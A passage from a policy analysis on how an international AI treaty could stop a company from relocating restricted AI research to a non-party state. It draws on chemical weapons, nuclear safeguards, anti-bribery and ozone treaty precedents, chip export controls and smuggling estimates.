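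Even this limited duty has spread slowly. By July 2024, 131 of the convention's 193 parties had fully extended their criminal law to nationals abroad, while 153 had fully banned chemical weapons at home, according to *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. These figures are based on governments' own reports. Bahrain, Ecuador and Honduras had every basic measure on the OPCW's list except the extension to nationals abroad. A year later, 27 parties had still reported no law at all, and only nine of those had answered the latest request for information, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). If an AI agreement did no better after 27 years, citizens of about a third of its parties could work in C without clearly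 committing a crime under their own country's law.

#### Controls on "US persons"

The United States uses a broader category. Under its export rules, a "US person" is a citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee with protected status, a company organized under American law (including its foreign branches) or anyone in the country. US persons need a license to support certain weapons programs abroad, even if their only support is their work and no American goods or software are involved.

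In October 2022 BIS extended this control to work that helps Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The rule therefore changed what a Dutch company did in China, because some of its employees were American. A year later BIS exempted many Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or allied countries.

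A case from the United Arab Emirates is closer to Larkmoor's because the work was done on computers. Three former US intelligence and military employees had worked there for an American company licensed to provide hacking services to the Emirati government. They then moved to an Emirati company and continued similar work without a license. In 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution. The case came after the work had gone on for years and the press had reported on it, so the law was more effective at punishing this research than at preventing it.

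People can also change their nationality. AMEC, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, disclosed in 2025 that its founder, Gerald Yin, had given up American citizenship and become Chinese again. Whatever his reason, the controls on US persons no longer applied to his work in China. The definition of a US person also excludes subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so an AI agreement would need an ownership test as well to cover them.

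#### Companies and the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 deals better with companies. It requires each party to make bribing foreign officials a crime and to hold companies liable as well as individuals. A party that prosecutes its nationals for other crimes abroad must do the same for bribery. The parties also review one another's laws and prosecutions and publish the results.

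That review has made some difference. In December 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's dealings with Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The other parties criticized both the decision and Britain's outdated law, and Parliament passed a new law in 2010. A company now commits an offense if anyone acting for it, including a subsidiary or agent, pays a bribe to win it business anywhere in the world. Its only defense is that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. An offense of failing to prevent restricted research would fit the Larkmoor case well, since A would not need to prove that headquarters knew what the laboratory in C was doing.

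Enforcement has been uneven, however. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International assessed 47 exporters and rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers. In February 2025 President Trump paused new American investigations, and the Justice Department later resumed them under narrower guidelines. An AI agreement that relied on one or two active enforcers would have the same weakness.

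A may also have trouble taking a suspect into custody, because it cannot send police into C and most extradition treaties apply only to conduct that is a crime in both countries. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader who sold Iraq the ingredients for mustard gas in the 1980s, lived in Baghdad until 2003, and Dutch prosecutors could try him only after he went home. A researcher willing to stay in C might never face a court, though the threat of prosecution would still deter people who wanted to see their families or work in a party state again.

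### The duty to declare work done abroad

The Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, is the best precedent for declarations. It treats a state's own research very differently from private research.

Article 2.a(i) makes a state declare nuclear fuel cycle research "carried out anywhere" if the state funds, specifically authorizes or controls it, or has it done on the state's behalf. The clause concerns research that uses no nuclear material, because engineers can develop a centrifuge to an advanced stage without any uranium. It covers seven areas, including enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. Article 2.b(i), on private research, covers only enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of some nuclear waste, and only work inside the state. For this research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information.

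| Who is behind the research | Research inside the state | Research abroad |
|---|---|---|
| The state funds, authorizes, controls or commissions it | The state must declare it | The state must declare it |
| A private body acts independently | The state must make every reasonable effort, in three areas | No duty |

Larkmoor's laboratory belongs in the bottom right-hand corner.

The gap resulted from the negotiations. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, explain that German officials said many scientific and industrial bodies planned and paid for their own research, mostly without having to register it. Japan said it could not guarantee that information from private companies was correct. Germany wanted to move private research into a weaker clause. The United States and most other speakers opposed this in October 1996, but the chairman's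 next draft made the change anyway, and nobody objected in January.

That draft covered state-backed research "carried out anywhere in" the state concerned. The final text drops "in" after "anywhere", so the duty applies worldwide. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the chairman's changes after the draft as only editorial, but the chairman agreed with Britain that the clause covered all research linked in any way to the state.

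An AI agreement could use the words "specifically authorized" to close most of the gap. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) list licensing as a form of state involvement, along with ownership, funding and administrative control. If A required Larkmoor to get a license for AI research abroad, the licensed research would count as authorized by A, and A would have to declare it. Larkmoor could still do the research without a license, but it would be breaking A's law.

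Governments also know more about private activity abroad than the negotiators of the 1990s assumed. Americans who do permitted nuclear work in other countries generally have to report it to the Energy Department within 30 days of starting. A US Treasury rule closer to AI research took effect in January 2025. It bars Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires them to report investments in those developing systems above 10²³. An American parent must also report such investments by foreign companies it controls. The rule applies to investments, so it would not cover a scientist who worked in China for a salary, but it shows that a state can impose a reporting duty tied to AI development in another country.

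### Article VIII of the draft agreement

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues includes one of these duties, may include another and lacks the third. Article VIII, paragraph 3 requires each party to prohibit and prevent prohibited research by any entity "within its jurisdiction". Paragraph 4 bars parties from assisting such research, including by funding, procuring, hosting or supervising it.

Paragraph 4 is addressed to "Parties to the Agreement", which are states. Read literally, it stops A's government from funding research in C but does not address Larkmoor doing so. Scher and colleagues evidently want it to cover private firms, since their notes apply it to a company with a foreign employee and foreign chips. To make each state's responsibility unambiguous, as they think it already does, the paragraph would need a sentence requiring parties to forbid their people and companies to do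 whatever the treaty forbids the parties to do. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains this requirement.

The table applies the reading that Scher and colleagues intend to Larkmoor.

| Activity | If A, B and C are all parties | If only C is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor pays for and supervises the research from A | A must stop it | A must stop it |
| The engineer runs experiments from B | B must stop it | B must stop it |
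| The provider hosts the chips in C | C must stop it | C has no duty |
| Inspectors want to examine the chips | They can ask for a challenge inspection in C | They need C's permission |

If all three states are parties, any one of them could end the project. Moving the chips to a non-party removes one state's duty and the inspectors' access, but the project remains illegal because Larkmoor still pays from A and the engineer types commands in B. Even a narrow, territorial reading of "jurisdiction" covers both acts.

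The draft covers much less if Larkmoor also moves the people. If B leaves the agreement too, only A has a duty. If a subsidiary in C then hires local staff, pays them from its local earnings and gets no instructions from headquarters, nothing prohibited happens in A, and A has a duty only on the wider reading of "jurisdiction".

MIRI has also published a version of the treaty to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose *Article I* makes parties prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". The word "jurisdictions" would be redundant if it meant only territory. But a court would probably want clearer wording before deciding that a state had agreed to police its companies worldwide. Nikitin, in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, quotes the clearer wording in ordinary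 safeguards agreements like Libya's, which includes activities "under its control anywhere".

Article VIII does not explicitly require parties to punish nationals abroad. Article IX requires each party to penalize "domestic researchers", which may or may not include a citizen who has emigrated. Parties also have no duty to declare research abroad, since they must monitor controlled research only within their jurisdiction. Inspectors may track the employment of people who used to do restricted research. The book version's *Article IX* adds their "whereabouts", which would at least reveal that several of Larkmoor's former researchers had moved to the same city in C.

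### When a state answers for a private firm

The wording matters because international law does not normally hold a state responsible for what its companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and of bodies to which it has given governmental powers. Under Article 8 it is also responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but owning a company is not enough to make the state responsible for what the company does.

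Courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels. It held the United States responsible for its own acts, including the training and arming, but not for the rebels' abuses, because there was no proof that the United States had "effective control" over the operations in which the abuses took place. In the *Tadić* case of 1999, an appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test for organized military groups. A state needed only "overall control", which meant supporting a group and helping to plan its general activities, without ordering each one. In 2007, the International Court of Justice kept to the effective control test in a genocide case between Bosnia and Serbia.

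If A's government orders Larkmoor to develop a training method in C, A is responsible under either test. If A pays for Larkmoor's work in C and helps plan the program, but lets the company choose the experiments, A might be responsible under the *Tadić* test but probably not under *Nicaragua*. It is also doubtful that *Tadić* applies to a company. If A knows about the laboratory and does nothing, the research is not A's own act under either test.

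The Commission's rule on complicity, Article 16, does not help much because it makes a state responsible for helping another state only if the other state is itself breaking international law. C has made no promise about AI research, so it breaks no law by hosting the research, and A is not an accomplice. A would be in breach only if the AI agreement banned assistance.

A state can violate a duty to prevent without controlling anyone. In the 2007 case the Court did not attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia, but found that Serbia had failed to use its influence with the killers to prevent it. The duty applied outside Serbia's territory, and states with more influence over the people concerned had to do more. They had to make a reasonable effort, but did not have to succeed. If an AI agreement included a similar duty with no territorial limit, A could not ignore Larkmoor's laboratory,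 because few others could influence Larkmoor as much. The Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention, though, and might not read "within its jurisdiction" as broadly.

### Host states that forbid compliance

Even if A imposes all these duties, C may still order Larkmoor's subsidiary to ignore them. US allies did this to the United States in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European firms had contracts to supply equipment. In June, President Reagan responded to martial law in Poland by extending an American ban on such exports to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under license.

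Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, had agreed to supply 21 compressors. Its parent told it to stop work, but in August the French government ordered it to deliver. When the first compressors left Le Havre, the US government promptly cut Dresser France off from American exports. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies to obey the American order. In the Netherlands, a court ordered Sensor, another American-owned company, to deliver its equipment, ruling that Sensor was Dutch and the United States had no jurisdiction over it. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

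This was a dispute among allies about a policy that the Europeans had rejected, as C would have rejected the AI agreement. The American order also required companies in Europe to break contracts there, so they could not obey both governments. A's law would be stronger if it applied to people in A. C can forbid a laboratory to close or to send its records abroad, but it cannot easily prevent A from punishing Larkmoor's chief executive for funding the laboratory.

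Blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey foreign measures, are now more common, but they are often less effective than France's order to Dresser was. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union updated its 1996 statute to cover them. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project anyway. Deutsche Telekom, which earns about half its revenue in the United States, ended its contracts with an Iranian bank, and the bank sued. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may have to prove that American sanctions were not its reason for ending a contract. But it also told national courts to consider whether forcing the company to keep the contract would cause it disproportionate losses.

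Companies in these cases mostly chose the larger market. Larkmoor would probably do the same if the parties included the United States and China, at least while it needed customers there. A local contractor in C with no foreign customers would have no such reason to obey A. C could also protect Larkmoor without a blocking statute by treating the laboratory's records as state secrets. The parties might get around this with a Security Council resolution modeled on Resolution 1540, if the permanent members agreed.

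### Checking a declaration from home

Suppose Larkmoor tells A that its laboratory in C works on medical diagnosis. No inspector may visit, so A and the other parties must test the declaration against evidence in their own territory. Payments would indicate the laboratory's rough size. Staff and travel records would show which of Larkmoor's specialists went there. A team that had spent years on training methods would be an unusual choice for a medical project. Plans and emails at headquarters might reveal what the work was really for.

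Scher proposes international search warrants for property, files and computers, possibly with approval from a judge appointed with the host country's consent. Research is difficult, and researchers usually keep notes on their ideas and experiments, so a search could find a lot. In this case the host would be A, a party, and inspectors could search Larkmoor's headquarters for evidence about C. States may be reluctant to use such a power. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory, but no party has ever demanded one.

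Other sources could help. The IAEA searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work, and Scher thinks this would transfer easily to AI, though it would only work for people who publish. The IAEA can also ask an importing state to confirm what another state says it exported. Nobody in C will confirm anything, because C is outside the agreement, but B could confirm that the engineer works for Larkmoor if B is a party.

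These checks would work much better against a company than against a government. If A's government is running the project, it writes the declaration itself and can falsify the records at home to match, as the German army did. The other parties would then need either their own access to Larkmoor's headquarters or honest accounts from a bank or supplier outside A.

Automated research would weaken the checks further because officials would have fewer salaries and flights to trace. A declaration might do harm if officials took it as proof that the laboratory was harmless, so they should record it as unverified until someone has visited the site.

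### What an AI declaration could contain

The IAEA guidelines are a good starting point because they already cover research in other countries. In one sample entry, the fictional state of Ruritania declares that its specialists are helping with a nuclear waste study in a neighboring state. Each entry includes the project's title and number, the state's connection to the work, its objectives and progress, and any foreign partner. The address must be precise enough for inspectors to find the site. A state with nothing to report must write "Nothing to declare", so it cannot later claim it overlooked the question.

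An AI version could work in two stages. Larkmoor would file an entry with A's government, with a senior manager's signature and penalties for lying, and A would pass it to the agreement's technical body. An entry for some controlled research in C might look like this:

| Item | Larkmoor's entry | Where parties could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to A | Larkmoor pays for the project and owns the results | Bank and tax records |
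| Who does the work | A contractor in C, with its address and beneficial owner | The contract, company registers |
| People | One engineer in B, two staff on assignment from A | Payroll and travel records, interviews |
| Chips | The data center's address, the cloud provider and any reseller | Invoices |
| Computing power | 20,000 H100-hours this quarter, about 3 × 10²² FLOP | Invoices, and attested logs if the provider keeps them |
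| Purpose | Testing for a general-purpose model, half finished | Plans and emails at headquarters |
| Transfers | Model weights sent to C, results sent back | Larkmoor's server logs |

Reports of research done abroad should describe it only in general terms. The IAEA asks for a summary of each project without technical details, and AI inspectors have an extra reason to do the same, because a full account of a better training method would spread the method.

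The IAEA receives research declarations once a year, which would be too infrequent for AI research because Larkmoor could rent chips, finish an experiment and close the account in a month. Quarterly declarations, which the IAEA already requires for exports of certain equipment, would be more suitable. Large training runs would still need approval beforehand.

A threshold would spare companies from declaring every small test. It could be the draft's reporting threshold for a single training run, 10²² FLOP, applied to everything a company does abroad in a year. At 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, this is

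10²² ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 7,000 H100-hours

or about $21,000 of rented computing power at $3 an hour. Adding up a year's experiments would prevent Larkmoor from avoiding the duty by splitting its work among providers. But Scher puts the computation behind about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalog at less than roughly 10²¹ FLOP each, which would cost only about $2,100. Larkmoor could develop several of these in a year without declaring anything. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also bring in many universities and small firms. A better rule might be to exempt small projects only if they involved nobody who had previously done restricted research.

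The agreement would also have to define what counts as relevant research. The IAEA excludes theoretical and basic science. For doubtful cases, it suggests asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help to develop one of the listed nuclear processes. An AI agreement could use the same questions for general-purpose AI, but the answers would be less reliable. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, so they could honestly have answered that their work was for a specific application. A declaration should therefore also cover new training methods and network designs, whatever their first use.

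## Trade conditions that shrink the supply of compute outside the agreement

Unlike declarations and criminal laws, which apply to Larkmoor and its staff, trade conditions limit the supply of chips in state C. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. If they sell only to states that accept monitoring, there will be fewer places to move restricted research to. This could work even if Larkmoor's own government helps it, as long as other parties control the supply.

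### Article VI of the draft agreement

In Article VI of the 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared, monitored facility. A factory that inspectors cannot track would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement's technical body would have to authorize sales, with a default answer that depends on the product and the buyer:

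| Product | Buyer in a party state | Buyer in a non-party state |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption, and the Executive Council must agree by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with authorization |

A presumption of approval means a sale goes ahead unless the technical body finds a reason to stop it, while a presumption of denial means the buyer has to argue for an exception. The rule for equipment is stricter because AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them. Without the stricter rule, a state could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

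Scher and colleagues think the plan is feasible because the supply of AI chips depends on so few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, so Taiwan's cooperation would matter more than that of most parties. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest features, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

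Like the draft's ban on assisting research, Article VI applies only to states, so each party would need a domestic law to bind companies like Nvidia.

Article VI would not stop a company in C from renting chips inside a party state. Scher and colleagues accept this because inspectors would monitor those chips. They add that, if necessary, parties could also bar non-parties from renting chips, or even from using AI models over the internet. A ban would give C a stronger reason to join, but it might also push C's companies toward unmonitored chips and openly released models, leaving inspectors able to check less of their work.

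### Chips that are already outside

A ban on new sales does not affect the chips C already has. The draft requires parties to find and register clusters in their own jurisdictions, but nobody has the authority to do this in C. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, even if old chips soon become a negligible share of the world's computing power, as some people argue they will.

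The old chips might also last longer than they do now. Owners often retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, but an owner in C who could not buy a newer one would have every reason to keep it running. Suppose there are 90,000 H100-equivalents outside the agreement, 1 percent of King's upper estimate of rentable chips, and a tenth of them fail each year. After ten years,

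90,000 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 31,000

would still work, enough for 31 of Larkmoor's 1,000-chip training runs at once.

Scarcity would raise the price of renting chips. If rents rose tenfold, an eight-chip server would cost $170,000 a month, and Larkmoor's 30-day run would cost about $22 million instead of $2.2 million. That price would deter a university or a small firm but probably not a large company that expected a breakthrough.

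Parties could also offer to buy the chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 90,000 of them would cost around $2.8 billion, roughly the value of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Some owners would refuse or demand a higher price. A buyback would also need a ban on new sales, or the sellers could buy replacements.

### Trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with rules like these is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs do the same damage wherever someone releases them, so a factory that moves abroad defeats the purpose of a ban at home.

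Parties had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). They also agreed to stop importing certain products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party was exempt if it could show it was obeying the limits anyway.

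The protocol also left open a ban on products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Technical experts advised against it in 1993 because the solvents often left no trace, and looking for traces would have cost far more than it was worth. An AI agreement would have a similar problem. Parties could stop C from buying chips, but a customs officer could not tell whether software from C was produced by a model whose training broke the limits.

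#### How much the trade rules achieved

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. By 1997 it had 163 parties, and the two dozen states still outside had no significant CFC industry. In 2009 it became the first environmental treaty that every country had ratified. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) gives much of the credit to the trade rules. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) does too, and explains that non-parties could trade the controlled chemicals with a shrinking part of the world.

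South Korea, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, is the strongest example. It made 36 percent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to American and European markets.

The timing of other countries' decisions to join suggests that money mattered at least as much as the trade rules. Those rules were in the text from the start, but very few developing countries besides Mexico joined before 1990. That year the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China and India had made clear that they would not join without one. The fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, plus $80 million for those two countries.

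The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the various incentives, but it suggests a plausible sequence in which the fund brought in China and India, and their membership then left so little trade outside the protocol that almost everyone else had good reason to join. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would begin with its two largest markets already inside, so it might need less money to give other countries the same reason to join.

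Some economists have questioned how much pressure countries needed. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested whether countries stayed out to benefit from others' efforts for free, and rejected that explanation. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting on its own. National income and differences in what countries valued explained most of the variation. But those cuts came before the trade bans took effect, so they are weak evidence about why South Korea joined in 1992.

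The protocol's record on relocation is more relevant to Larkmoor than its membership. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade rules were mainly meant to attract members or to stop factories from moving. The OECD found very few documented cases of CFC producers relocating to escape the protocol. The trade rules probably discouraged relocation, because a company that moved could not sell its products back to the parties.

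Larkmoor would be harder to discourage. CFC users could switch to other chemicals or methods, which cost less than most people had expected, but a restricted training method may have no permitted substitute. Larkmoor also would not need to ship anything back through customs.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on transfers

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules and restricts trade in each according to its danger. Rautenbach and Kumar explain in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that parties may not send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, to non-parties. Since April 29, 2000, three years after it took effect, the convention has also banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, apart from some consumer goods and weak mixtures. One Schedule 2 chemical, thiodiglycol, is useful for dyeing textiles but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Schedule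 3 chemicals have large commercial uses, so non-parties may still buy them if their governments certify who will use them and for what, and promise not to pass them on.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 87 parties when it took effect in 1997 and now has 193. Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organization that runs it, believe the trade rules helped to bring states in. The evidence for this is weaker than for the Montreal Protocol, because most governments did not want to make chemical weapons and had little reason to stay out. The trade rules did not bring in Syria, which did want such weapons. Syria joined only in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and it used chemical weapons again afterward. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still not parties.

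An AI agreement could also set different rules for different products. Article VI already treats AI chips more strictly than other advanced chips, and a certificate like the one for Schedule 3 chemicals might suit the chips in cars and phones. But a three-year delay like the one for Schedule 2 chemicals would be a mistake for AI chips, because non-parties could stock up before the ban began. King's figures imply that the main chip designers sold an average of about 5 million H100-equivalents a year from 2022 to 2025. If non-parties bought 1 percent of that each year for three years, they would accumulate about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

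Treaties can also fail when goods pass through non-parties. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, a party could accept a non-party's permits if they were comparable to its own. According to de Anzizu, wildlife traders used this rule to make illegal goods look legal. In 1994 the parties decided to accept such permits only from states that had told the CITES secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them. If an AI agreement let some non-parties buy chips, its technical body would similarly need to approve their monitoring first, because a promise from C's government would not be enough.

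De Anzizu adds that World Trade Organization rules do not prevent treaties from restricting trade with non-parties, but that the restrictions should match those between parties, or a court might treat them as discrimination. Article VI would be easier to defend if any state that accepted the same monitoring could buy chips on the same terms, whether or not it had joined the agreement.

### How many chips would leak out

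The US controls on chip sales to China provide the best evidence of how well a chip ban works. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

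Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling. Separately, it estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and how many chips each sold. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. They are not fully independent, because both probably count some of the same chips.

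Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of it, but gives a range from 10 to 80 percent. Two cases also account for nearly 90 percent of the reported diversions:

- US prosecutors accuse people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment puts a figure only on the $510 million worth that it says reached China in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered were diverted there.
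- Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 are.

The 660,000 smuggled chips would be about 3 percent of the world's stock. An AI agreement ought to keep that share lower, because its inspectors would track chips from the factory, while the present controls rely heavily on sellers knowing their customers. Smugglers have also had an unusually large and willing market in China, where selling banned chips is legal. Such sales would presumably become illegal if China joined, though they might stay legal in C.

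Even so, the agreement would have to do much better to stop a project like Larkmoor's. If only a tenth as many chips leaked, 66,000 would still be outside the agreement. To keep the leak below 1,000, inspectors would have to account for all but one chip in every 22,000. But smuggled chips would be harder to use for a large run. Dealers in China have often sold them in lots of dozens or a few hundred, so a buyer who wanted 1,000 might need several dealers, any of whom could reveal the purchase. A single purchase of a dozen chips would be enough for many early experiments, though.

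#### Location checks

A chip that could prove its location would make smuggling much easier to detect. The usual method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message that can only be answered with a secret key stored inside that chip, and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in two milliseconds, the round trip is at most 400 kilometers, so the chip is within 200 kilometers, a range that includes Johor. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

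A fast response proves that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its key. A slow response is inconclusive because the network may be busy, and a chip that never responds might be broken, switched off or in another country. Inspectors would then have to visit, which they could do in a party state but not in C, a non-party state.

This technology was still immature at the start of 2026. In December 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it had built software to estimate a chip's location from such delays, but installing it was optional. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required location checks on exported AI chips. China objected to the idea, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and remote shutdown features in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. If China helped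 to lead an agreement, it would probably want to examine any such feature closely or help design it.

Scher and colleagues are cautious about relying on checks inside the chip. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could withstand secret cheating by a capable government, and as of November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. They think engineers could then add these features to existing chips within one or two years, but only if inspectors already knew where the chips were, because an owner hiding a chip could refuse to update it.

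Location checks also would not detect rentals. The chips that ByteDance rents in Johor are where their owner says they are, so they would pass the checks.

#### Chips from other suppliers

Article VI depends on outsiders having no other supplier. The main alternative today is China's chip industry. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia makes many more, but 2,000 Huawei chips, 1 percent of that total, would be enough for Larkmoor's large run, even though each is somewhat slower than an H100.

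If China joined the agreement, inspectors would track these chips too. If it stayed out, it could supply C, and the trade conditions would be much less effective. This is one reason the draft begins with both countries.

A non-party could also try to build its own chip industry. China's chipmakers have produced AI processors without ASML's most advanced machines by getting more out of older ones, but they began with a large industry, many engineers and years of foreign equipment purchases. A state starting with none of these would need a very long time, and Article VI would deny it most of the equipment.

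### Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

The states that now host other countries' computing would largely determine how many chips stayed outside the agreement. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all trade heavily with both the United States and China, and each earns money from AI chips differently.

Malaysia provides land, electricity and water for data centers. By the end of 2024, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had announced plans to spend a combined $17 billion or so there, but much of the money spent on a data center goes to foreign chip companies. ByteDance's 36,000 chips are worth about $2.5 billion. Their servers would draw roughly 64 megawatts, and that electricity would cost about $70 million a year at an assumed 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Malaysia also gets construction work, some permanent jobs and taxes, but it keeps much less than the announced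 investment.

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit, under its 2010 trade law, to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. The permit may help stop shipments of these chips to China, but it does not restrict who can rent them in Johor. The draft agreement would require Malaysia to accept much more, including inspectors inside its data centers.

**Singapore** mainly handles billing for chips that are shipped elsewhere. In its fiscal year ending in January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, to customers in Singapore, but products shipped there made up less than 2 percent of revenue. Singapore has little spare land or electricity for data centers, so it would lose less hosting business than Malaysia if it joined the agreement. It might lose some trading business, although legal sales would still need companies to arrange them.

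Singapore's government says it has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. Many of those servers had gone on to Malaysia. A treaty might suit Singapore better than unilateral controls, because Singapore would be enforcing rules it had agreed to.

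The United Arab Emirates wants to become a major AI power. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, enough to run roughly 3 million H100s. The Emirati government promised to tighten its rules against diversion. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati AI company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

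G42 is the best evidence that access to chips can change a hub's behavior. It used to work closely with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Under American pressure it removed Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. G42 gave up an existing partner for better chips and accepted outside security conditions, which is roughly what a whole country would have to do under Article VI.

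Other hubs would face a similar choice about whether to join. If Malaysia stayed out, its existing data centers could charge more for a few years, but Nvidia could not sell it new chips. If Indonesia joined while Malaysia stayed out, new data centers would go to Indonesia. Each hub that joined would make staying out less attractive for the rest, as each new party did under the Montreal Protocol. If Malaysia joined, it would lose customers who wanted to train large models, but it could still earn money from running existing models, which the draft permits.

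Access alone might not persuade some hubs to join. An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's fund and pay for inspectors' equipment, the cost of moving small clusters into monitored buildings, and some of the lost business. It could also promise new members a steady supply of chips, because investors will not build a data center that takes years to pay for itself if a committee can cut off its chips at any time.

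### The cartel objection

Critics could fairly describe Article VI as a cartel of the two leading AI powers. Through the Executive Council, the United States and China could jointly limit how many chips the world made, and either could block a sale of chipmaking equipment to another party. American and Chinese companies could keep using models trained before the agreement with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but a newcomer in India or Brazil could not train a new one at that scale. A state that refused these terms might also have trouble buying advanced chips for uses unrelated to AI.

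Malaysia's complaint about the Nuclear Suppliers Group was similar. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues acknowledge ethical concerns about using trade restrictions as a policy tool, even though they admire the Montreal Protocol. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack legitimacy and credibility. They lack credibility when exporters would also be hurt by them. The AI Diffusion Rule, probably the closest any government has come to Article VI, lasted only four months before BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

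Scher and colleagues reply that members benefit because they can buy, make and use AI chips without other states treating this as a threat, since inspectors can confirm what the chips are doing. They compare this to nuclear safeguards, which let a country run reactors if it accepts inspections. A cartel usually restricts supply so its members can charge more, but the United States and China would also give up the most, since they do most of the frontier training that the draft bans.

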